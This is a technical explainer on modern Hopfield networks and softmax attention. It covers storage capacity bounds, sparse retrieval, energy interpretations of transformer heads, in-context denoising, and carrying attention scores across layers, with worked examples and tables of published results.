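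a = (2/(d − 1)) · (1 + ln(2βK²p(d − 1))) and b = 2βK²/5

and let c be the solution of c(a + ln c) = b. If c is at least (2/√p)^(4/(d−1)), then with probability 1 − p the network can store at least

N = √p · c^((d−1)/4)

random patterns. The condition on c looks technical, but it is the same as requiring this formula to give at least 2.

The top rows of the table show two examples from Ramsauer and colleagues, both with p = 0.001. The other rows show the theorem's results for a head with 64 entries per key and the standard β.

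| d | β | K | c | c must be at least | Value of the formula for N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 3.155 | 2.394 | 7.4 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1.372 | 1.251 | 11.0 |
| 64 | 1/8 | 1 | 1.154 | 1.301 | 0.3 (condition fails) |
| 64 | 1/8 | 3 | 1.416 | 1.301 | 7.6 |

In the worked examples of exponential capacity, the theorem guarantees storage of about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 11 in 75. For a standard head with K = 1, it guarantees nothing, because the capacity formula stays below 0.4 for every failure probability from 0.001 to 1.

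With K = 3 the condition holds, and the guarantee is 7 whole patterns, slightly fewer than the classical network's estimate of 9. This setting also requires a logit of about 71 between a key and itself, which seems unrealistic for a typical head, given the average logit range of 5.7 in Gemma 2B. The guaranteed noise tolerance is tiny, because the proof uses spheres of radius 1/(βNM), which for seven patterns is about 0.2% of a pattern's length.

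### Why an exponential guarantee can be nearly empty

The guarantee does grow quickly as d increases. With K = 3 and β = 1/√d, it rises from 7.6 at d = 64 to about 106 at d = 128 and 5,200 at d = 256. "Exponential" describes this growth but not its starting point, which is low here because the formula multiplies by √p (0.03) and raises a number close to 1 to the power of only a quarter of the dimension.

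The proof is also very conservative. It treats every competitor as if it were as close as the nearest one. The margin it requires, 2/N + ln(2N²βM²), grows like 2 ln N, whereas the margin rule requires only ln N plus a constant. Lucibello and Mézard found that in high dimensions, for small β, the bound's exponent is only a tenth of the true one.

They obtained the true value by comparing two terms in the energy at a stored pattern, the pattern's own exponential and the sum of the exponentials of all the other patterns. For random patterns, this sum behaves like the random energy model, a well-studied system in physics. In the limit of large d, the network retrieves a typical pattern if the pattern's own term is larger than the sum and fails if it is smaller. The argument is not fully rigorous, but simulations at small d agree reasonably well with it.

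For the four rows of the table, their large-d formula gives about 10¹⁴, 2 × 10²⁰, 1,800 and 4 × 10¹⁸ patterns, compared with guarantees of 7, 11, none and 7. Applying the formula at such small d is a rough extrapolation, but the gap is so large that the guarantees must be weak mostly because of the proof.

The figure of 1,800 for the standard head follows from a short calculation. If keys have length 8, each has a logit of 8 with itself, while its logits with random competitors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A competitor's exponential then averages e^0.5, so N competitors together equal the target's own term, e^8, when N is e^7.5, or about 1,800. At that point the target has half the weight. For a weight of 0.9, the limit is about 200 keys. With 200 keys, a query can be about 44 degrees away from the target in a random direction before the target's weight falls to one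 half, so typical noise does far less damage than the guarantee's tiny spheres suggest.

Capacity is exponential in d if β stays fixed, but standard attention shrinks β as 1/√d. Lucibello and Mézard show that capacity then grows as exp(√d) if the typical size of the entries stays the same. Quadrupling the number of entries in each key therefore squares the capacity instead of raising it to the fourth power. The guarantee of Ramsauer and colleagues weakens more under this scaling. With K = 1, keys would need about 1,120 entries before it covered at least two patterns.

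Capacity also depends on how the patterns are distributed. For patterns on a sphere, it keeps rising as β increases, although the regions of attraction become very small. If the entries are independent Gaussians, the patterns differ in length, and a long wrong pattern can have a larger dot product with the query than a short right one. The capacity for a typical pattern then levels off at exp(d/2) as β increases. Lucibello and Mézard do not prove an exact capacity for storing all patterns at once, but their lower bound levels off at 2^(d/4).

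### Better placement and sparse weights

Even if training spreads keys more evenly than chance would, their length limits how many softmax attention can retrieve. Suppose N keys of length M each serve as their own query and each must get a weight of at least w. Then no softmax denominator can exceed exp(βM²)/w. The dot products over all pairs average to the squared length of the mean key, which can't be negative. Since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, the average denominator is at least N. So N is at most exp(βM²)/w. For keys of length 8 with the standard β and a weight of one half, that is about 6,000, however the keys are arranged. A head that gives one token most of the weight in a much longer text must have longer queries or keys.

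Unlike the capacity theorem, this upper limit rules out some results for a trained head. The theorem gives a lower bound for random keys, so a head that retrieves more patterns than the bound is consistent with it, and a head that retrieves fewer may have keys that aren't random.

*Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) removes the limit by replacing the softmax with functions that can set weights to exactly zero. One of these, sparsemax, finds the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the vector of logits. If one logit exceeds all the others by at least 1, its weight is exactly 1. In the three-key example at β = 1, the logits are 1, 0 and −1, so sparsemax returns item 1's value exactly, whereas the softmax gave it a weight of 0.67.

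The required lead, which Santos and colleagues write as m, doesn't depend on the number of competitors. It is 1 for sparsemax and 1/(α − 1) for α-entmax, a wider family that includes sparsemax at α = 2. As α approaches 1, the function approaches the softmax and the required lead grows to infinity, which is why softmax retrieval is never exact.

Their retrieval theorem again allows any patterns, provided that the target is not a weighted average of the others (it lies outside their convex hull). The target is then a fixed point if and only if its separation is at least m/β. If all patterns have length M and the separation is at least m/β + 2Mε, every query within distance ε of the target reaches it exactly in one update. Hu and colleagues had proposed the sparsemax version in 2023, but their error bound did not give conditions for exact retrieval.

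Since the required separation no longer depends on N, the maximum capacity is the largest number of points that fit on a sphere with every pair at least a given angle apart. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a spherical code. For patterns placed in this way, Santos and colleagues obtain a capacity of order (2/√3)^d, provided that M² exceeds 2m/β. The base corresponds to a minimum angle of 60 degrees. At d = 64, the capacity is about 10,000, ignoring a constant factor. Keys of length 8 meet the condition with sparsemax and the standard β, and the theorem then holds for query errors of up to 19% of the key length in any direction.

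Santos and colleagues also give a version for random patterns on a sphere, which shows how much capacity depends on the noise tolerated. With the same keys and a failure probability of 0.001, the formula gives about 70 million patterns if queries are perfect, but only about 11 patterns if queries may be off by 10% of a key's length in the worst direction. Both figures again leave out a constant factor. Another variant returns a chosen number of patterns together, which suits a memory that should recall several related items.

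### Real images are not random patterns

A test on photographs shows that the figures for random patterns can be badly misleading. In *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, Zhao and Tang (2026) stored images directly as patterns, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to make the queries, and applied one update at β = 1. They counted a retrieval as successful if the mean squared error was below 0.1, and a network passed if at least 90% of its retrievals succeeded.

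The standard modern Hopfield network failed on all three main datasets with 10 images, the smallest number tested. One was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. For random patterns of that dimension, Lucibello and Mézard's formula gives a capacity hundreds of digits long. The criterion was lenient, since noise of this size has a mean square of 0.09, and a network that returned the query unchanged would usually have passed.

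The likely explanation is that pixel values are never negative, so all images overlap strongly, and bright images have large dot products with almost any query. Normalising the logits raised the standard network's capacity on CIFAR-10 to 870 images, which suggests scale caused much of the problem. Zhao and Tang's own network, which first passes every pattern through a nonlinear function, handled at least 500 images without that normalisation and 5,000 with it. They prove that its capacity, like the standard network's, is exponential under assumptions about random patterns, but these theorems don't predict the difference between the two networks on photographs.

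Applying any of these capacity results to a language model would first require measuring the lengths of its queries and keys and the separations between its keys.

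## Do the heads of trained transformers behave like Hopfield networks?

*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) concludes that every attention head implicitly minimises the Hopfield energy, because attention matches one Hopfield update. The paper's own network adds noise to the updates to generate new samples and, unlike a trained transformer, uses the stored patterns as both keys and values. Trained transformers also differ from Hopfield networks in several other ways.

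### What the identity leaves out

Most of these differences do little damage if the energy belongs to a single query and the keys stay fixed.

| Difference | Effect on the energy of a single query |
|---|---|
| Separate query and key projections | None, because the energy takes the query as given |
| Causal mask (tokens cannot attend to later ones) | None, because the sum simply runs over fewer keys |
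| Rotary position encoding | Each query position needs its own rotated copy of the keys |
| A single update | The energy does not rise, but the state may still be far from a fixed point |
| Values that differ from the keys | The theorem no longer describes the output, unless the state includes the values |
| An output outside the query's space | The output cannot serve as the next query |
| Residual stream (each layer adds its output to the token's vector) | The energy needs a different form, which has no minimum |

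The usual reply about the values is that attention is a different type of associative memory. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) splits one-step retrieval into three operations. The memory compares the query with every stored pattern, exaggerates the differences between the resulting scores, and uses the scores to weight a set of outputs. In an autoassociative memory, the outputs are the stored patterns themselves, so a damaged pattern retrieves its intact version. Attention is a heteroassociative memory, in which the outputs can be anything, as when a face retrieves a name.

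This reply defends the description of attention as a memory but not the energy argument, because the general energy function that Millidge and colleagues derive contains the stored patterns but no separate set of outputs.

One can recover more of the argument by joining each key to its value, much as Ramsauer and colleagues store training examples with their labels. The stored patterns are then the pairs (kᵢ, vᵢ), and the initial state is (q, 0), with zeros in place of the value. The zeros add nothing to the dot products, so the first update uses exactly the attention weights. It replaces the zeros with Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, the output of attention, and cannot raise the energy of the joined state.

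The fixed points change, however. In the three-key example at β = 1, the query (1, 0) settled on a blend of all three keys. With the values joined to the keys, the same query settles close to item 1, which ends up with 99% of the weight, because the partly retrieved value helps to pick out item 1 at the next update. Both networks have the same first update, and a transformer head computes only that one, so the attention formula alone does not determine which fixed points the head has.

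The residual stream raises a separate problem, since a Hopfield update replaces the state instead of adding to it. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) uses an energy without the term ½|q|², which leaves −L(q). Its gradient is −Σᵢ αᵢkᵢ, so a gradient descent step of size one adds the weighted average of the keys to the state. Because −L is concave, the step lowers it unless that average is zero. But −L keeps falling as the state grows, so the state has no minimum to settle in, and the metastable states of the original network disappear. This energy also leaves out the normalisation that transformers apply to each token's vector before computing the query.

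Rotary encoding can be used with an energy function, but it is inconvenient. It rotates each query and key by angles that depend on position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between them. Moving the whole rotation onto the keys keeps a valid energy for each query position. But in the layers that Xu and colleagues build, the keys are also the values, so each query position would need its own set of values too. To save memory, they switched to ALiBi, a simpler scheme that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each logit and can easily be included in the energy.

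The claim that one attention step does not raise some energy is defensible for a single query, but saying that the step minimises that energy is much too strong.

### The 2020 survey of BERT's heads

Ramsauer and colleagues looked for their three kinds of fixed point in pretrained BERT models, which use the text on both sides of each word. For each head they found k, the smallest number of attention weights needed to reach a sum of 0.90, took its median over many sequences, and then sorted the heads into four classes. In the table, N is the number of tokens, and the last column is for the 12-layer BERT-base.

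| Class | Median k | Range for 512 tokens | Hopfield interpretation | Where the class is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | above N/2 | 257 or more | Average over nearly everything | First layers |
| II | N/8 to N/2 | 65 to 256 | Large metastable state | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III | N/32 to N/8 | 17 to 64 | Medium metastable state | Last layers |
| IV | up to N/32 | 16 or fewer | Small metastable state or single pattern | Layers 6 to 8 |

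Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT and followed its heads over time. Many heads in the middle layers moved into class IV after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, around the time of the second large drop in the loss, and then barely changed for the rest of the 1.45 million steps. They wondered whether settling this early was useful or a harmful artefact.

Because many heads in the lower layers average over most of the text, "Hopfield Networks is All You Need" proposed replacing them with heads that weight positions by a learned Gaussian curve. In BERT-base, such a head needs 1,024 parameters to set its weights, whereas an ordinary head's query and key matrices have 98,304. If a head can be replaced this way, it is hardly acting as a content-addressed memory, since it doesn't need queries or keys.

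The survey was an early and useful description of how attention spreads out at different depths, but it did not really test Hopfield theory. The count k comes from one softmax, whereas a fixed point results from repeated updates, and k can be smaller or larger than the number of keys blended at the fixed point. In the three-key example at β = 1, the two largest weights sum to 0.91, so k is 2, but the fixed point blends all three keys. At β = 10, a query 44 degrees from the first key towards the second gives these keys weights of 0.56 and 0.44, so k is again 2, but further updates take the query to the first key alone.

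Attention sinks also make k ambiguous, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink has a k of 1, just like a head that retrieves one useful token. The four classes cover every possible value of k, so no head could have contradicted the theory. The same values could also be described as the number of observations within a kernel smoother's bandwidth.

To test this properly, an experimenter would take each head's own keys and queries, repeat the update until the state stops changing, and compare the result with the theorems' predictions. The experimenter would still have to decide whether the state includes the values.

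### Symmetry and a shared energy

A more ambitious version of the Hopfield reading gives all the tokens one energy, which falls as they update together. Let xᵢ be the vector of token i, and let A = W_QᵀW_K, so that the logit between tokens i and j is β xᵢᵀAxⱼ. A natural shared energy is

F = −(1/β) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(β xᵢᵀAxⱼ)

Gradient descent on F moves token i in the direction

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ A xⱼ + Σⱼ αⱼᵢ Aᵀ xⱼ

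where αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. The first sum has the form of attention, with A in the role of the value and output matrices. The second appears because a change in xᵢ also changes the key that other tokens see. A transformer layer doesn't compute it.

If A is symmetric, both sums use the same matrix, so leaving one out may do less harm. The match is still not exact, because the softmax normalises each query's weights separately. If the three keys in the example are tokens and A is the identity, then at β = 1 token 1's weight on token 2 is 0.24, while token 2's weight on token 1 is 0.21.

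A causal mask rules out a shared energy more decisively. If tokens descend one energy and a change in token 1 affects the update of token 2, then a change in token 2 must also affect the update of token 1. A causal mask prevents token 2 from affecting token 1. A model with this mask can therefore have a separate energy for each position, given the tokens before it, but not a single energy for all of them. Researchers have had to design models specifically to have a single energy. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, the Energy Transformer rebuilds the whole transformer block as gradient descent on one engineered energy.

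Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured how symmetric A is in dozens of open models. Their symmetry score compares the sizes of the matrix's symmetric and antisymmetric parts. Apart from a constant factor, it is the cosine similarity between A and its transpose. They give its range as −1 (antisymmetric) to 1 (symmetric), with random matrices near 0.

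A second score, the directionality score, compares the total length of unusually long rows and unusually long columns. It is negative when the columns' total is greater, which means that a few features of the attended token have an outsized effect on the logits. The table gives median scores across layers. Encoders learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and decoders learn to predict the next word.

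| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | Encoder | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | Decoder | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | Decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to training. When token j helps to predict token i, the training step adds a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ to the matrix. An encoder uses most pairs in both orders and with similar strength, so the additions are roughly symmetric overall, whereas a decoder uses each pair in only one order, so its additions lack this symmetry.

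They supported this account by training 12-layer models in both ways. The symmetry scores started near zero and grew much more in the encoders, while the middle layers of the decoders became strongly antisymmetric. Starting an encoder with equal query and key matrices also helped on two of three datasets. On Wikipedia, the encoder reached the ordinary model's final loss in 20% fewer epochs. On the third dataset, a collection of online comments, the final loss was slightly worse.

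Some models don't fit the average difference between encoders and decoders. ModernBERT, an encoder, is about as symmetric as GPT-2, a decoder. BERT-tiny, also an encoder, has a directionality of −0.79, more extreme than nearly all the decoders, and the published table lists Llama 3 8B twice, at −0.65 and 0.01. Most of the decoders with symmetry scores closest to zero have several query heads sharing one set of keys. The 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, which don't share keys this way, score 0.12 and 0.17, while the 70 billion parameter version, which does, scores 0.02. The sharing may therefore explain part of the gap between encoders and decoders. The score also describes a layer's combined matrix, so individual heads could be much more or less symmetric than the layer as a whole.

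The symmetry of A doesn't matter for a single query, because the query's energy doesn't depend on how the model computed the query. For a shared energy, a score of zero means that A and its transpose are unrelated, so the directions in which the missing second sum would push tokens can't be inferred from the first. But the causal mask already rules out a shared energy for decoders. The measurement is more informative about encoders such as BERT, where a shared energy is possible and a score of 0.51 leaves a sizeable antisymmetric part.

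### Context as a gate in Llama 3

In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, the query alone decides what the network retrieves. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis et al., 2026) adds a gate for each stored pattern. The context opens some gates more than others, and an open gate raises its pattern's score in proportion to a coupling strength λ. A helpful context therefore widens the target's margin, and the margin rule gives the margin needed for retrieval. In simulations with 50 random patterns in 10 dimensions, a larger λ kept retrieval accurate at higher levels of query noise.

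They then looked for the same structure in Llama 3 8B, Meta's 32-layer model, when it learns a task from examples in its prompt. The stored patterns were the rows of the model's unembedding matrix, which holds one vector ζ for each vocabulary item and converts the final state into next-token scores. The query q was the model's internal state for a question without examples. To get the context vector c, they subtracted this state from the state with examples and averaged the difference over many questions. Each vocabulary item then received the score

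ζ·q + λ ζ·c

On SST-2, where the task is to label a film review as positive or negative, the best combination of layers and λ reached about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for the model itself with the examples in its prompt. Accuracy was much lower on AG-News, which has four labels, and TREC, which has six, partly because the model did worse there too. In a separate test on factual questions, adding a context vector from correct examples strengthened the right answer, while adding one from deliberately wrong examples shifted probability towards other answers.

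The formula equals ζ·(q + λc), so the experiment adds one fixed vector to the model's state and reads out the answer as usual. Since c is the same for every review, it can favour the two label words over the rest of the vocabulary and shift the balance between them, but any information that distinguishes one review from another has to come from q. Choraria and colleagues conclude that context narrows the set of candidates and the query then chooses among them, but their formula allows c and q no other roles. The informative finding is that a state computed without any examples already separates positive from negative reviews so well.

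The paper also gives evidence from the unmodified model. When the prompt contains examples, the probability read from the model's internal states concentrates on the label words in the later layers, whereas without examples it stays spread out. This fits the paper's account, but any model that has learnt to answer with one of two words would have to show something similar.

The simple formula is a first-order approximation that leaves out the distinctive parts of the theory. It omits competition between similar memories, because the geometry of a real unembedding matrix made that impractical, and feedback from retrieval to the gates, because a single transformer layer has no loop. It also replaces the learned projection from context to gates with the identity. Testing the formula can confirm that the effect of examples is roughly additive on an easy task, which earlier work on "task vectors"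 had also found without any Hopfield theory, but it can't confirm a fixed point or a feedback loop. It also reveals little about attention heads, since the formula contains no head's queries or keys, and the stored patterns are model weights, not tokens in the context.

### Layers that have to follow an energy

Xu and colleagues trained transformers whose layers are derived from an energy, rather than looking for one in ordinary transformers. Each position has its own energy, which depends on the tokens up to that point, and attention is one gradient step on it. This requires each head to use one matrix for both keys and values, and another both to compute its query and to write its output, which halves the number of attention parameters. A similar constraint on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, removes a third of their parameters.

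They compared these models with standard Llama-style ones of 86 to 162 million parameters, each trained on the same number of tokens as its counterpart. Replacing only the attention layers made text prediction slightly worse. Replacing only the feed-forward layers worsened it more. Widening the replacement feed-forward layers to restore the parameter count made the models slightly better than the standard ones, but required more computation.

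Taking a second gradient step within each layer consistently improved the results, and some two-step attention models beat the standard ones with fewer parameters. Models built entirely from two-step layers trained stably and predicted text about as well as the standard models. They did better in a further test at 256 million parameters, but there they had two extra layers to make up for some of the missing parameters. A third step brought no consistent gain, possibly because training through many repeated steps is difficult.

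The benefit of a second step is the most interesting result for the Hopfield reading, which treats attention as an unfinished descent. Running an ordinary attention layer twice did not help and sometimes hurt, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. However, an ordinary layer recomputes its keys on the second pass, while the energy-based layer keeps them fixed and updates only the current token, so the fixed keys might be responsible for the improvement. Good performance also depended on a term, absent from standard heads, that compares tokens entry by entry across their full vectors.

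In these experiments, small language models perform almost as well when their attention has to follow an energy function. This doesn't establish that ordinary heads follow one, because nothing in normal training ties their matrices together. The first-layer head of the induction circuit suggests that some don't, since it matches on position but returns a token's identity. A head with tied matrices could do this only by keeping position and identity in one vector, like the joined keys and values above.

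The constraint also suggests a direct test for ordinary models that requires only their weights. If a head takes a gradient step on this energy, the product of its output and value matrices must equal the product of its query and key matrices, up to a constant factor.

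## A trained attention layer that removes noise in one step

Ordinary training can lead an attention layer to the Hopfield form if the task suits it. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained single layers to remove noise from a vector. Each layer had one free matrix in place of the query and key projections and another in place of the value and output projections. Nothing in the setup tied the two matrices together, but after training both were close to multiples of the identity matrix. They were therefore nearly proportional to each other, as a gradient step on the Hopfield energy requires. With matrices of this form, the same vectors serve as keys and values.

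### The task and its best possible answer

Each prompt contains L clean vectors x₁, …, x_L, all from one probability distribution, and a noisy query q. The query is one more vector x from the same distribution, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every entry. The layer's loss is the squared distance between its output and x. Every prompt uses a new distribution, so the layer has to infer it from the context instead of storing it in its weights. The prompt doesn't contain x, so the layer can't look it up.

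Under squared error, the best output is the posterior mean, the average of all the vectors that x could be, weighted by how probable each is given q. If p is the density of the clean vectors, Bayes' rule gives

best answer = ∫ x exp(−|q − x|²/2σ²) p(x) dx / ∫ exp(−|q − x|²/2σ²) p(x) dx

The squared distance is |q|² + |x|² − 2x·q. The term |q|² is the same for every x, so it cancels between the top and the bottom. If all clean vectors have the same length, |x|² cancels too, which leaves exp(x·q/σ²). The layer doesn't know p, but it can replace both integrals with averages over the clean vectors in the prompt:

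best answer ≈ Σₜ xₜ exp(xₜ·q/σ²) / Σₜ exp(xₜ·q/σ²)

This is softmax attention with β = 1/σ² and the context vectors as both keys and values. Smart and colleagues prove that its output converges to the best answer as L grows, for any distribution on a sphere centred at the origin. They point out that the normalisation step in many transformers puts token vectors on such a sphere, apart from a learned rescaling of each entry.

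In this derivation, β reflects how precise the query is, a meaning it lacks in the lookup reading. A noisier query could have come from more of the clean vectors, so the layer should average more widely.

### What training found

In the experiments, every vector had 16 entries and each prompt contained 500 clean vectors. The clean vectors came from random 8-dimensional subspaces, from random spheres of radius 1, or from eight small clusters centred at random points on a unit sphere. From here on, β is the scale of the learned query-key matrix and α is the scale of the value-output matrix.

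For subspaces, the best answer projects the query onto the subspace and shrinks it by a third. Linear attention, which uses the dot products themselves as weights, can do this without a softmax if αβ = 1/3. The trained linear layer had αβ = 0.327 and reached the lowest possible loss, which is 5.33 by the paper's formula, compared with 16 for returning the query unchanged. A softmax layer did about as well with β = 0.194 and α = 1.607, because a softmax with a small β is nearly linear.

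For spheres, the softmax layer came close to the lowest possible loss, but its scales differed somewhat from the theoretical α = 1 and β = 10. A scan over both scales showed a long valley where the loss depended mainly on their product, and the trained layer lay in the same valley as the theoretical optimum. For clusters, α was about 1 and β was 5.1, whereas the theory gives β = 10 for clusters shrunk to points. The clusters in the experiment had some width, so their vectors differed in length and dot-product attention was not exactly optimal.

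The evidence for shared keys and values is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exponential energy. Linear attention, which corresponds to a classical Hopfield-type energy, was enough for the subspaces and also worked for the spheres.

The identity matrices also depend on the coordinates. When Smart and colleagues applied the same invertible linear map to every vector in the prompts, the best matrices took a different form, which training found. A head in a language model could therefore be removing noise even if its weights don't look like identity matrices.

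### Why further updates make the answer worse

With these weights, the layer takes one gradient step on the Hopfield energy, apart from the extra scale α. In this task, repeating the step until the state settles usually makes the result worse.

The three-key example shows why. Suppose that the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) are the only possible clean vectors and are equally likely, and that the noise variance is 1, so the best β is also 1. For the query (1, 0), the possible outputs have these expected squared errors:

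| Output | Vector | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One update | (0.58, 0.24) | 0.61 |
| Closest key | (1, 0) | 0.85 |
| Plain average of the keys | (0, 0.33) | 0.95 |
| Fixed point | (0, 0.44) | 0.98 |

One update gives the lowest error, even though its output is not a stored vector, because the noise leaves a one-in-three chance that the true vector is (0, 1) or (−1, 0). Further updates remove all the information the query contained about x, because every query leads to the same fixed point. That fixed point has a higher error than an average computed without the query.

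Smart and colleagues show the same effect with 20 clean vectors on a circle of radius 1 and a noise variance of 10. After 50 updates, the estimate can lose its dependence on the query. This follows from Ramsauer and colleagues' theorem, because β is small enough here to leave only one fixed point. The noise is extreme, with a standard deviation about three times the radius. With little noise, the result of one update can be almost the same as the fixed point, as it is for the query (1, 0) at β = 10.

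In a talk on the work, Smart and colleagues said that the single step optimally combines information from the query and the context, while exact retrieval loses detail about the query. For example, when the clean vectors lie on a sphere, the best answer to a typical query at the training noise level is about three quarters of the way from the centre to the surface, where there are no clean vectors. This answer is the posterior mean, which minimises the average error, so further processing cannot improve on it when the context is large.

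Extra steps can help if the context is noisy too, but they should act on the stored vectors. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (Smart, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) analysed such a network with weights set by hand. In its early layers, every vector moves a little towards a weighted average of its neighbours, which gradually undoes the spread that the noise added. The last layer then applies one attention step to the original noisy query, using the cleaned vectors as keys and values. On data from two clusters, the error approached the best possible value as the context and the number of layers grew. The noise variance determines how far the vectors should move in total before the cleaning stops, and a long skip connection has to carry the original query past the cleaning layers.

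### Recovering a pattern that nobody stored

A single step can also clean up noisy memories, but only within a limited range of β. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) studies an exponential Hopfield network that stores only noisy examples of the patterns it should retrieve. The P hidden patterns, called archetypes, each have d entries of +1 or −1. The network stores n examples of each archetype, and each entry of an example is correct with probability (1 + r)/2. The query is a new noisy example. The network applies one softmax attention step over all nP unlabeled examples and keeps only the signs of the result.

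One of Alemanno's simulations used d = 1,000 and 100 archetypes with 16 examples each. Each example had about 74% of its entries right.

| β | Where the weight goes | Entries of the output that match the archetype |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 0.013 | Examples of all archetypes | Little better than chance |
| 0.013 to 0.085 | Many examples of the right archetype, and some of the others | Up to 96% |
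| Far above 0.085 | The single closest example | About 76% |

The examples of the right archetype contain different errors, so in the middle range of β, a weighted vote among the examples cancels most of the errors. As β increases, fewer examples count in the vote, until the network returns one example with all its errors.

The upper edge of the window comes from the scatter of the dot products. Those between the query and the n examples of its own archetype have a standard deviation of √(d(1 − r²)), and the largest of them typically lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above their mean. The softmax settles on a few of the closest examples at about

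β_high = √(2 ln n) / √(d(1 − r²))

This is the freezing transition of the random energy model, the same physical system that Lucibello and Mézard used to calculate capacity.

At the lower edge, the noise from wrong archetypes equals the noise that remains in a vote among the right examples. Alemanno measures the remaining noise by ρ = (1 − r²)/(nr²). An example of the right archetype has a dot product with the query that is larger by dr² on average, so the other archetypes fade exponentially as β grows. The edge is at

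β_low = ln[(P − 1)(1 + ρ)/ρ] / (2dr²)

The wrong archetypes are unrelated to one another, so their contributions largely cancel. The right examples therefore need a combined weight of only 19% at the lower edge and about half at the best β in this simulation.

The window's lower edge falls like 1/d and its upper edge like 1/√d, so the window widens as the dimension d grows. The upper edge is about four times the lower edge at d = 250 and about ten times at d = 4,000. The standard β of 1/√d lies below the upper edge whenever there are at least two examples per archetype. But for a head with 64 entries and examples like those in the simulation, it lies above the lower edge only if there are at most 8 archetypes. A trained head could avoid this limit by using longer queries or keys.

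Within the window, the number of archetypes hardly matters. In a test with d = 4,000, 2,000 archetypes and ρ = 0.25, the attention step got 95% of the entries right. A classical Hopfield network got 69%, even though it first used labels to average each archetype's examples.

As in the three-key example, repeating the update made the result worse. With 800 archetypes and the same ρ, one step got about 95% of the entries right, but repeated updates converged to a stored example, which had only about 72% right. Repeated updates recovered the archetype only when ρ was below about 0.06, which here means that at least 86% of each example's entries were correct. The best answer was not a fixed point in either case, so further updates moved away from it, to a blend that ignored the query in the three-key example and to a single stored item here.

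For images, Alemanno stored 256 examples per class from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and predicted the class whose examples received the most weight. Accuracy was highest when β was more than twice the upper edge of the window. It reached 90% for digits and 80% for clothing, compared with 71% and 62% for matching each image to a class prototype. At that β, the weight within the right class was spread over only about 3 of the 256 digits or 10 of the 256 clothing images. A class such as "shirt" contains several kinds of image, so a few close neighbours are a better guide than the class average. The window therefore applies to data with a single common pattern per class, and concentrating on a few examples is not always a failure.

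Training doesn't necessarily find the window either. Alemanno trained a head with one adjustable vector per example and an adjustable β to restore corrupted copies of the stored examples. The vectors mostly ended up close to the examples, but β was 2.4 to 10 times the value that best recovered the archetypes. Resetting β by hand made the head as good as one that used the examples themselves. Training favored a large β because the correct output was an example already in memory, and a large β helps to copy it. Smart and colleagues trained on targets that were not in the context, so their training did not favor copying in this way.

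### Carrying attention scores from layer to layer

The derivation of attention from a Hopfield network also makes an assumption about time. In the full network of Krotov and Hopfield, some units hold the state, and others, the hidden units, hold a score for each stored pattern. The attention formula follows only if the hidden units adjust instantly to the state. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, let them adjust gradually. In the version they tested most, the scores h that go into the softmax at layer n are

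hₙ = ½hₙ₋₁ + ½(the layer's own logits)

A layer's attention therefore depends half on its own queries and keys and half on the scores from earlier layers. The layer's output is half its input and half the usual weighted average of the values. The change adds no parameters and little computation.

The table compares models trained from scratch with and without it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. ViT is the Vision Transformer, which classifies images.

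| Model | Data and measure | Ordinary attention | Carried-over scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | WikiText-103, perplexity | 22.87 | 20.70 |
| GPT-2 Medium | WikiText-103, perplexity | 20.85 | 19.61 |
| Llama-style | WikiText-103, perplexity | 14.49 | 14.29 |
| Llama-style | CNN/DailyMail, perplexity | 19.36 | 18.97 |
| Llama-style | BookCorpus, perplexity | 23.76 | 23.50 |
| ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-100, accuracy | 73.1% | 72.0% |
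| ViT-Large | CIFAR-100, accuracy | 72.9% | 75.8% |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet, accuracy | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Perplexity fell by 6 to 9% in the GPT-2 models but by only 1 to 2% in the more modern Llama-style ones. There was no clear effect on CIFAR-10, an easier image task. When Masumura and Taki reused the ImageNet models on four other image collections, accuracy rose on three but fell from 95.0% to 83.6% on the fourth, which covers dog breeds.

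They attribute the gains to less rank collapse, in which token vectors become nearly identical, as in the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues describe. In untrained networks made only of attention layers, the differences between tokens practically vanished by the fourth layer with ordinary attention, but with carried-over scores they were still about 40% of the total size after 12 layers. In trained GPT-2 Medium, the large group of almost identical token vectors also disappeared. Carrying over scores doesn't fully solve the problem, since 12-layer networks without skip connections failed to learn with either kind of attention.

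Hopfield theory suggested a useful change to the architecture, but the gains don't show that standard attention was already an associative memory. Masumura and Taki use separate keys and values, and acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee that energy falls. Each layer also computes new keys, so the scores passed to it refer to a different set of stored patterns. Earlier researchers had reused attention scores across layers without deriving the idea from a Hopfield network.

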